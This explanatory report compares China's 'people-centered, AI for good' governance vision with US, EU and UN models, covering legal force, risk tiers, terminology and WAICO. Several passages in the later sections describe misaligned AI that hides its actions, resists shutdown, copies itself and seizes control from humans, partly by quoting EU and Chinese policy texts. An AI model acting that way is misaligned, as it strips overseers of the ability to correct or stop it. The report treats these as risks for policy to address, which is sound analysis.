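# China's "people-centered, AI for good" vision compared with US, EU and UN models of AI governance

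## What does China's vision say, and what is it being compared with?

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has promoted its own view of how the world should govern artificial intelligence (AI), which it sums up in the phrases "people-centered" and "AI for good". This report compares that view with three other models. Since 2025 the United States has built its policy around winning a technological race. The European Union (EU) regulates AI by law and describes the AI it wants as "human-centric". At the United Nations (UN), a group of experts has recommended ways for states to govern AI together.

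Each model is set out in a different kind of text. China's is a diplomatic proposal, which President Xi Jinping put forward on 18 October 2023. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), introduces its clauses with "we would like to suggest the following". AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, labels the initiative "enacted" in its entry *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), but the initiative puts no legal duty on any government or company. The main American text, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, is presidential policy. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* explains that an executive order required the plan, but the plan is not itself an order. Its 90 or so items for federal agencies are called "Recommended Policy Actions" in the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), and a later president can drop them.

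The EU's AI Act is a binding statute, in force since 1 August 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* notes that most regulators elsewhere had settled for guidelines. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 1*, the Act is meant to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The UN report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), is advisory. It was written by a body of 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The report represents a majority consensus among them, and no member had to endorse every point. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits its seven recommendations with inspiring the Global Digital Compact, which UN member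 states adopted in September 2024.

These differences limit any comparison. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the AI Act, but the Initiative has no binding rules, so its promises are easier to make. China is also writing to other governments, while the White House writes to its own agencies, the EU to companies that sell or use AI, and the UN's experts to member states. Comparing the Initiative with the AI Act therefore means comparing China's hopes for the world with legal duties that European lawmakers negotiated article by article. China's domestic regulations would be a fairer match for the Act.

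Shared vocabulary also makes the comparison harder. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which words occur close together in official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. The best-connected term was "high risk" in the EU texts, "risk" in the American ones, and the Chinese word for safety and security in the Chinese ones. They conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things, which are a product to certify in the EU, a system to optimise in the US, and an infrastructure for the state to keep stable in China. Some of that difference probably comes from the type of document, since any product-safety statute will be full of certification terms. The American texts also include an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Even with these limits, the same word can't be assumed to mean the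 same thing in each government's texts, and this caution applies most to the Chinese terms.

### The 2023 Initiative

The Initiative has a short preamble and eleven clauses. In the preamble, China asks states to put "equal emphasis on development and security". The opening clause says that "people-centered" (以人为本, literally "taking the human being as the root") AI development has the goal of increasing the wellbeing of humanity, on the premise that it ensures "social security" and respects "the rights and interests of humanity". "Social security" here means the safety of society as a whole (社会安全 in the Chinese original, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*), not welfare such as pensions (社会保障). "Rights and interests" (权益) is also looser than "human rights" (人权), a term that does not appear in the text.

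It is harder to establish who the "people" are. Decoding China's *People-centred*, an entry in a critical dictionary of Chinese political terms, traces the phrase to a Communist Party slogan of the early 2000s. It argues that official usage blurs the distinction between the individual (人), the people as a collective (人民) and the nationality or ethnic group (民族). The Party claims to represent the people and treats their interests as its own, which sidelines the rights of individuals and ethnic groups.

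Chinese philosophers have read the phrase more generously. Xu (2004), in *以人为本与人类中心主义辨析*, took it to include human dignity, equal human rights and the development of individuality, with the survival of humanity as an ultimate concern. Li (2005), in *"人本"与"民本"*, treated "human-based" and "people-based" as related but distinct concepts. Both are works of philosophy written long before the Initiative, so they show what the phrase can mean but are weaker evidence of what the Initiative's drafters meant.

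The Initiative's wording suggests that "people" means humanity. Its goal and premise both use 人类 (humankind), and the collective term 人民 (the people) does not occur. Individuals appear in the clause on privacy and among the parties whom China invites to take part in governance. The collective sense is still used within China, though. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *中国式现代化视域下人工智能发展的价值旨归*, tie "AI for good" to the Party formula 以人民为中心 ("centered on the people") and root both in Marxist thought. None of these readings gives an individual a right to assert against a state. By contrast, Article 1 of the EU's AI Act refers to a charter of fundamental rights that courts apply.

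States get much firmer protection. Under the sovereignty clause, anyone who supplies AI products or services to another country should respect its sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. In the Chinese original, but not the English version, suppliers should also accept that country's legal jurisdiction. China also opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". In the Chinese version, it opposes exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology for these purposes, so the objection is aimed at whoever leads the field.

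Under the clause on "AI for good" (智能向善, literally "intelligence toward the good"), AI should respect international law and fit "humanity's common values" of peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. None of the six is defined, so governments with very different ideas of democracy can all sign up, and none could use the list to show that another had fallen short. The clause also covers misuse by terrorists, extremist forces and organised criminals. On military AI, it asks all countries, "especially major countries", only to be prudent and responsible.

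China next says that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It calls for sharing knowledge and making AI technology open source. It also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. China names no country, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Chinese text refers to *malicious* (恶意) obstruction, while the English version omits the adjective. This small difference matters because Washington presents its chip controls as a security measure and would deny any malice.

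The Initiative calls for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels, with "tiered and category-based management". It does not define the levels or specify which systems belong in them. It also calls on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". Shorter clauses cover privacy, discrimination, ethics review and the use of AI to guard against AI risks. In the last clause, China supports "discussions" within the UN framework on creating an international institution to govern AI, a more cautious commitment than support for the institution itself.

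### One word for safety and security

Much of this depends on the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) defines safety as whether a system will harm its surroundings, and security as whether threats in the surroundings will harm the system. A self-driving car that misjudges an obstacle although nothing in it has broken is a safety problem. An attacker who gets past the signature check on a software update is a security problem, and may cause the same crash. Chinese engineers call both *anquan*, so reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may check for faults and forget to consider attackers. Zhao therefore proposes a separate word for security, *anbao* (安保).

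Official translators have to choose each time whether to render *anquan* as "safety", "security" or both. The bilingual text of Xi's 2026 speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, translates the word differently in two passages about AI, giving "secure and controllable" in one and "safe, secure and controllable" in the other. China's technical framework for AI risk, drafted to implement the Initiative, has "Safety" in its English title, but its list of principles opens with a vision of "security", as the copy in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025) shows.

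Critics think the problem goes beyond translation. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that Chinese standards for AI *anquan* put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list of risks, so the word also covers the regime's political security. Guo and Zhang's word counts partly support this. "Stability" was the term most closely associated with *anquan* in their Chinese texts, with a score of 0.242, but "testing" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225) were almost as close, so political stability is evidently only part of the meaning. "Controllable" (可控) is similarly broad. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst, notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

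### What China added in 2025 and 2026

The World AI Conference in Shanghai published the next major text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), on 26 July 2025. The plan is no more binding than the Initiative. It has six principles: AI for good and in service of humanity, respect for sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. The English version does not use the phrase "people-centered."

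The plan then lists thirteen actions, more than half of which concern building and using AI. China asks for faster innovation, adoption across industry, new power supplies and data centres, open-source communities, shared high-quality data, and governments that lead by using AI in health care, education and transport. Other actions cover energy and water efficiency, technical standards, help for developing countries, dialogue among companies and researchers, and support for two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. One action is mainly about safety. It goes beyond the Initiative by proposing shared information on threats, emergency response and systems for tracing AI services. The plan omits the 2023 passages on military AI, exclusive groups and manipulated opinion, which makes it easier for other governments to welcome.

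Wu (2025), in *From innovation to deployment*, sees the plan's central idea as measuring progress in AI more by wide use than by laboratory breakthroughs. Wu thinks this could speed up digital inclusion in poorer countries, but finds the plan's promises of inclusion state-centric and short on working mechanisms. For instance, the plan pledges green computing without transparent carbon accounting or independent checks.

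According to the official English text of his speech at the same conference on 17 July 2026, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also welcomed the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai. His four "observations" were that countries should innovate openly, keep AI secure and controllable (he warned about loss of control), protect the diversity of civilizations, and build global governance together.

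The slogan also changed, from "AI for good" to 向上向善, officially translated as "for the positive and for good". *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, uses "uplifting and good", which is closer to the Chinese. The expression had already appeared in China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which encouraged "uplifting" content, so it also implies a view of what a model should produce.

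The observation on civilizations goes furthest beyond the Initiative. In 2023 China wanted the *development* of AI to fit humanity's common values. Xi now wants people to use those values to "shape the values of AI" itself, but he also wants AI not to erode "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries". These two demands are in tension unless the common values are broad enough for each country to interpret in its own way. Speaking as the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, Sun (2026) gave the official interpretation in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, saying that AI should not reflect the culture of only one country or region and that China helps other countries build models in their own languages.

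Johanna Costigan, another contributor to DigiChina, doubts that China would keep the promise when it conflicts with its political aims. Taiwan is building a language model using its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters, and Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. The speech's wording would allow Beijing to exclude Taiwan, because it refers to protecting the cultures of countries and Beijing does not regard Taiwan as a country.

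### The case its proponents make

The fullest Chinese defence of the people-centered vision is *China's Threefold Path in Leading Global AI Governance* (2026), written by Chen Zhimin, a vice president of Fudan University, for the Party newspaper *People's Daily*. Chen argues that better technology does not bring wellbeing to everyone by itself, because the outcome depends on the values and institutions people choose. Chen therefore says that human dignity, rights and safety should guide AI from research to use, and that algorithms must not displace human judgment. Chen's "primacy of the human person" is the closest the official literature comes to answering the charge that China's vision leaves out the individual.

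Most of the case, however, is about countries. Huan Yu Ping (2026), also in *People's Daily*, cites World Bank findings that high-income countries hold the overwhelming majority of places on the list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, and a report that puts Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity below 1 percent. The commentary warns that without coordinated action, this gap will grow into a wider divide between North and South. It contrasts "oil thinking", which treats data and computing power as scarce goods to hoard, with "water-flow thinking", which treats AI as a public good.

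The proponents rely on two further premises to argue that the gap is an injustice. Xi describes AI as a product of "humanity's collective wisdom", which implies that everyone has some claim on it. Sun warns against letting "a few countries or companies" monopolise AI resources, which implies that they are partly responsible for the exclusion of others. If both premises hold, poorer countries are owed access to AI, and helping them is more than charity. Chen accordingly writes of rights to develop, use and benefit from AI, and of an equal part in making the rules. Xi warns of "new historical injustice". Both premises are open to dispute. The companies that train frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, pay for the chips and research themselves, and a government that withholds chips for fear of their military use will say that it is protecting its security. Xi's reply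 is that states should not overstretch the concept of national security or place their own security above that of others.

Sun speaks of helping "*other* Global South countries", which counts China among the disadvantaged. Costigan finds that claim increasingly strained as China's economic power grows. Kendra Schaefer, writing in the same forum, sees the open-source offer as a chance for China to make the world dependent on its technology. That criticism applies more strongly to the data centres, training programmes and technical standards in the rest of the offer than to open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so a government that has done so can keep using the model whatever Beijing later decides.

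## What should AI be kept safe from, and for whom?

The White House's July 2025 Action Plan seeks to "achieve global dominance" in AI. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* contrasts this goal with Beijing's language of cooperation. On the plan's view, American companies' lead most needs protecting, and domestic regulation is one of the main threats to it. The plan's text in AGORA describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

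### American values and national security

The administration also wants what AI tells Americans to reflect free speech and "American values", and the plan gives federal agencies three tasks to that end. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance, should delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its framework for managing AI risks. Federal buyers should contract only with developers whose language models are objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office inside NIST, should check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

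President Trump turned the purchasing rule into an executive order on the same day. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admits uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's examples of harm include an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings.

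The order itself is not obviously neutral. It calls DEI a dogma, and its definition of DEI includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists study and argue about. An agency that rejected a model for using those concepts would be taking a side. The administration's defence is the order's narrow scope. The order applies only to government purchases, and it says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" on the private market. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the standing instructions they give a model. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government, so an American who gets a slanted answer from a federal chatbot can't sue under it.

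The plan's technical passages are closer to mainstream safety research than its rhetoric suggests, though their aim throughout is to protect the nation. The plan acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It calls for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attack, because the armed forces can't rely on an unpredictable system where lives are at stake. It also wants CAISI to work with developers to test whether frontier models give dangerous help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommends checking foreign models for backdoors, and treats American models as a "preview" of what adversaries will soon have.

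The US government is much less receptive to concerns about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that "so-called existential risk" was an ideological fixation and a danger to progress, alongside social equity and "climate catastrophism". According to the UN transcript, he also warned that improper use of AI can "reinforce systems of political control and social engineering". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* interprets the speech as scepticism about any large-scale risk that would justify global rules. That interpretation needs qualifying, because the US government tests models for help with nuclear and biological weapons and so does believe in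 some large-scale risks. Kratsios objects to international rules and to speculation about extinction.

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) complained that UN forums maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". The Daily Tribune (2026) reported the rest of the argument, that policy focused on safety and speculative risks entrenches the leading companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Compliance costs do weigh more on small firms, so the argument is somewhat persuasive against broad licensing, but it is weaker against tests for the handful of companies that can afford to train a frontier model. Just Security calls the claim that regulation hinders innovation unfounded and cites Uber, which adapted its business to local rules and prospered, but one company's history doesn't settle the question. The US administration has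 since moved some way toward safety commitments, in a voluntary accord with AI companies in September 2026.

### The EU's tiers of risk

The EU's AI Act has a longer list of things to protect. Article 1 covers health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". It also lists the single market and innovation, so the Act is partly an economic law. Article 3 defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a rare disaster and a common injury can both count as serious risks.

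Companies don't have to work out that combination from scratch, because lawmakers sorted many uses of AI into tiers in advance:

- **Banned uses.** These include social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. The ban covers companies as well as governments.
- **High-risk uses.** Software that screens job applications is an example. Its provider must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.
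- **Uses that call for openness.** A chatbot's provider must make sure that users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.
- **Everything else.** The Act places almost no duties on a spam filter.

Rules based on how AI is used fit general-purpose models badly, because the same model can screen job applicants and write malware. The Act therefore has separate rules for such models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely because many other products depend on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

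A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same text needs about 3.6 × 10^25, which is well above it. Because the threshold measures only training compute, it can miss a small model that better training methods have made as dangerous as an older, larger one. But a company can calculate the figure before anyone knows what the model can do. To allow for errors, the law lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and it lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold that does.

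The EU AI Act is unusually direct about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose training has given it aims its developers did not intend. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among possible systemic risks. It also mentions models that copy themselves or help with weapons or cyberattacks. A recital creates no duty by itself, but regulators and courts use it to interpret the duties in the articles.

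### Harms sorted by victim

The 2024 report of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body sorts AI risks by vulnerability, meaning by who or what could be harmed. Its categories are individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. Manipulation and surveillance are listed under individuals, for instance, and damage to elections and to the integrity of information under politics and society. Concentrated power and dependence on foreign technology are economic risks, and heavy use of water and energy is an environmental one. If a diagnostic tool were faulty, the body's experts would look beyond its overall error rate and ask whether the errors fall mostly on patients left out of the training data.

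This keeps overlooked groups in view, but it doesn't tell a government with a limited budget where to start. The experts do supply a common standard by basing AI governance on the UN Charter, international human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals. They also count underuse of AI as a risk. If excessive caution keeps a working diagnostic tool out of a clinic that has no specialist, its patients are harmed. China's argument about unequal access rests on a similar idea, but the experts tie the idea to human rights law, while Chinese texts prefer the looser term "rights and interests".

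The experts took no position on human extinction. They reported meeting people who feared it, said they did not know which future was more likely, and concentrated on the near term. Diplomats have spoken more openly about the danger, although they tend to attribute it to how people use AI. Speakers at the September 2025 debate warned that the misuse or weaponization of AI could pose an existential threat, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

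### People-centered and human-centric

The Chinese and European slogans share a goal. Recital 6 of the AI Act gives the ultimate aim of "human-centric" AI as increasing human wellbeing, and the 2023 Initiative describes the aim of "people-centered" AI in almost the same words. The two approaches differ in who can complain when AI makes someone's life worse.

Suppose a public agency in an EU country uses a high-risk AI system to help decide who receives welfare benefits, and the agency turns a woman down. Under the AI Act, she can ask the agency to explain the system's part in the decision and can complain to the national authority that supervises such systems. She can also go to court and argue that the agency breached her rights under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Act gives people less protection where the state's coercive powers are greatest. It does not apply to military or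 national-security uses, and it lets police use live facial recognition in public for certain purposes, such as finding a suspect in a serious crime.

The Initiative gives a Chinese applicant nothing comparable, but China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 entitles her to an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect her, and lets her refuse decisions that a machine makes alone. The law also covers state bodies. Chinese judges can't strike down a statute for violating constitutional rights, so if the legislature narrows these protections, she has no legal route to restore them.

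Chinese diplomats have adopted a little of the European vocabulary. At the Security Council, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that people-centered AI must be based on respect for "human dignity, rights and interests". The Initiative's clause on people-centered AI had not mentioned dignity, and Ma did not say who could invoke it or against whom.

The governments that China addresses may gain more from its model than their citizens do. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, Iria Puyosa, a researcher on technology and democracy, observes that "secure" data flows in Chinese policy often mean data under state control. Puyosa adds that digital-rights groups in Africa and Latin America fear Chinese-influenced data rules will enable surveillance. One reply, implied by the commentaries in *People's Daily*, is that a right to an explanation of an AI system's decisions is little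 use in a country too poor to have the system. That is a good argument for sharing AI, but it doesn't explain why the people who receive it should have weaker claims against their own governments.

### Does China's target include misaligned AI?

China's fullest list of AI harms is in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which two bodies under the internet regulator published in September 2025. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). They include political content, falling demand for labour, emotional dependence on chatbots, and terrorists learning about nuclear or biological weapons from a model. The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, while privacy, discrimination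 and jobs have been secondary concerns.

The list covers misaligned AI only if "loss of control" means more than an operator losing control of a system to a hacker or a software fault. A misaligned system is a harder problem because it may hide what it is doing or resist being switched off.

Chinese technical guidance does recognise this danger. The framework's first version, from 2024, warned of AI that acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. It listed this among the ethical risks of using AI rather than among flaws in models and algorithms. The 2025 version calls for humans to keep the final decision and proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that the update brought existential risks into policy, including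 AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. An emergency switch can stop a system that has broken down, but it is weaker protection against a misaligned one, which might anticipate the switch and copy itself elsewhere first.

China's top leader came to the subject later. Xi (2026), in *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, a speech to the Politburo on 30 January 2026, covered fields including nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. The Chinese text lists "technology out of control" (技术失控) among the new risks to prepare for, along with ethical lapses and misuse of data. The official summary available at the time, as translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), said only that China must "guard against related risks". On 8 July, Xi described AI to the country's scientists as an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword".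 Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) called this an escalation.

Nine days later, Xi applied the phrase directly to AI in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). He asked governments to take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) and to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In Chinese, the two adjectives suggest risks that arise within the technology and risks that follow from its use. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the "inherent and secondary" risks but omits the sentence on loss of control. The omission matters little, since the summary also omits many other sentences and keeps the demand for human control.

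Rebecca Arcesati, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI and thinks he probably meant systems that run amok. But she doubts that China's leaders are worried about alignment as the international safety community understands it. The word "inherent" could refer to flaws in how developers design models. But an essay in the Party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. A society could lose both by relying too much on systems that work exactly as their makers intended.

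Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, puts more weight on where the warning appeared. Chinese leaders used to mention safety in passing or at the end of a speech, but Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". According to Lu, the dangers of the most capable systems seemed remote while Chinese models lagged, but those models are now approaching the frontier, and a government that wants to lead globally has to address concerns that other countries share. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

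The two readings are compatible because Lu describes how much attention Xi pays to the danger, while Arcesati asks what Xi thinks causes it. The technical guidance strongly suggests that Chinese policymakers have considered misaligned AI, but the speeches don't show that Xi has it in mind. A binding duty to test models for deception or resistance to shutdown before release would be stronger evidence of concern about misalignment. Sheehan and Singer suggest that Beijing has a motive to keep AI under human control, because an AI that escaped it would also escape the Party's control. That motive would make the cause of the escape matter less to Beijing.

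### One chatbot under four models

A company could publish the weights of a chatbot that answers political questions frankly and is very good at finding flaws in software. That skill could help defenders repair their systems and attackers break into them.

In China, the chatbot's political answers would cause the company trouble first. If the company offers the chatbot to the Chinese public, the 2023 rules on generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion. The chatbot's ability to find software flaws is covered mainly by guidance. The 2025 framework warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but in response it only calls for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from a model to others built on it.

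American officials would look first at the software flaws. CAISI could test the chatbot with the developer's cooperation, but the Action Plan lets the developer decide whether to publish the weights, and it favours open models for their "geostrategic value". The administration would regard the chatbot's political answers as free speech, with two exceptions. The chatbot must meet the two principles of the "woke AI" order if a federal agency wants to buy it, and CAISI may check the answers for propaganda if the company is Chinese.

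Under the AI Act, European regulators have little reason to object to the chatbot's frank political answers. The chatbot would become high-risk if its provider intended it to influence how people vote, and illegal if it used manipulative techniques that caused significant harm. Its skill with software matters more if its training passed the compute threshold, because the developer would then have to test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights would not remove those duties, but it would make them harder to carry out because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

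The UN's experts would classify the chatbot's answers under information integrity and elections, and its hacking skill under security. They might also list underuse if poorer countries could not get the chatbot. Their method would not settle whether the company should publish.

If the company removed the political answers, most of China's binding objections would disappear, but the American security concern would remain. China's content rules would still apply if the company removed the hacking skill instead, but the US government would lose its main reason to test an American-made version.

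| Model | Protected interest | Named harms | View of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Human wellbeing, social stability, sovereignty, equal access to AI | Forbidden political content, criminal and terrorist misuse, technological monopoly | Xi warns of it without giving a cause; non-binding guidance includes AI that seizes control |
| United States | Technological lead, free speech, national security | Heavy regulation, ideological bias, cyberattacks, weapons, foreign backdoors | A research problem, mainly for defence; Kratsios dismisses existential risk |
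| EU | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Social scoring, manipulation, unsafe or unfair high-risk systems, systemic risks | A possible systemic risk of general-purpose models, with alignment named in a recital |
| UN experts | Human rights, vulnerable groups, sustainable development | Discrimination, disinformation, concentrated power, underuse | Left open, with a focus on the near term |

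## Who should make the rules, and who should enforce them?

The four models also give officials different powers over a chatbot that is dangerously good at hacking. European officials could order it off the EU market and fine its developer. American officials could only ask to test it, and UN officials would have no authority over it. Chinese regulators have strong powers at home, but internationally the Chinese government wants states to agree on rules as equals, with no authority above them.

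### States as equals, and a new body in Shanghai

China favours multilateral governance, in which states make the rules together and each has an equal say. The alternative is multi-stakeholder governance, in which companies, researchers and civil groups also take part. The 2023 Initiative invites those groups to contribute but calls for decisions by consensus, a gradual approach, and full respect for differences between countries' policies. Chinese diplomats call the UN the main channel for governing AI, since almost every state belongs to it.

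The reasoning is that AI affects every country, but companies in only a few build the most capable models. If those few countries wrote the rules, they could do so to protect their lead. Xi said AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" and not one country's solo performance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

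Consensus protects small states from being overruled, but it also gives every government a veto, so the rules can go no further than the least willing state will accept. Equality among states also does not help people with a complaint against their own government, since China's principle of non-interference treats such complaints as a country's internal business.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described it as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. For almost a year, no country formally announced that it was joining.

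On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding WAICO. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian members. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July. That brought the total to at least 37.

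The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the UN Charter and "adheres to the people-centered principle". It is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's announcement mentions no power to inspect a laboratory, bind a member to a standard or penalise a breach. The guidelines Ma described would therefore apply only where governments chose to adopt them. This suits China's view of sovereignty. It also suits China's interests, because any power to inspect American laboratories could be used on Chinese ones.

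Whether WAICO helps the UN or competes with it is disputed. Beijing presents it as support for multilateralism, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a precedent for cooperation. When China founded it in the mid-2010s, many in Washington feared it would rival the World Bank, but the two banks went on to finance projects together.

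On the less friendly reading, China has built a forum that it can steer more easily than the UN. WAICO is independent, so the General Assembly can't direct it, and its headquarters are in Shanghai. It also covers training and technical standards, which the UN's own advisers wanted the UN to coordinate. The analysts TNW cites call WAICO a body for developing countries outside *Western* frameworks, such as the AI Act and the G7's work on AI, which is a milder charge than competing with the UN. WAICO would become a real competitor if its members agreed on standards in Shanghai and then voted for them as a bloc in UN agencies, or if it took money meant for UN programmes. It is a long way from that, with 37 signatories compared with the UN's 193 members.

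### American exports and company self-policing

The US government wants to shape AI abroad through trade and alliances instead of treaties. Pillar III of the July 2025 Action Plan, which covers diplomacy and security, recommends selling friendly countries the "full stack" of American AI, meaning chips, models, software, applications and standards as one package. The Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, warns that countries that can't buy this from America will turn to its rivals. It also calls for tighter controls on chip exports and pressure on allies to adopt matching ones.

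The same pillar directs American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It argues that the UN, the OECD, the G7 and others have produced burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

Michael Kratsios stated the position more bluntly in New Delhi in February 2026, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and that centralised control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. He defined a country as sovereign in AI if it owns and uses the best technology available and decides its own future with it. He said that it was unrealistic for any country to build everything at home, and that American companies would build the infrastructure and the buyer would own it.

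Kratsios backed this with several offers to developing countries. American development agencies and a new World Bank fund would help finance purchases, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" within the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers. A National Champions Initiative would let a partner country's own companies supply parts of the package.

Owning an American-built data centre does not make a government fully independent, because it still needs replacement chips and Washington can refuse to license them. Kratsios replies that American suppliers do not seek to lock customers in, and that encryption can keep sensitive data under local control. His reply addresses spying more than the risk of losing supplies. The United States also already regulates some foreign companies through its export controls, which cover some goods made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese chipmaker may have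 to obey them. Washington regards those controls as national security law, but they reach much further than the local governance that Kratsios recommends to others.

At home, the administration wants companies to accept checks without being legally required to. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part in the resulting framework. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls this a full circle, because Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office.

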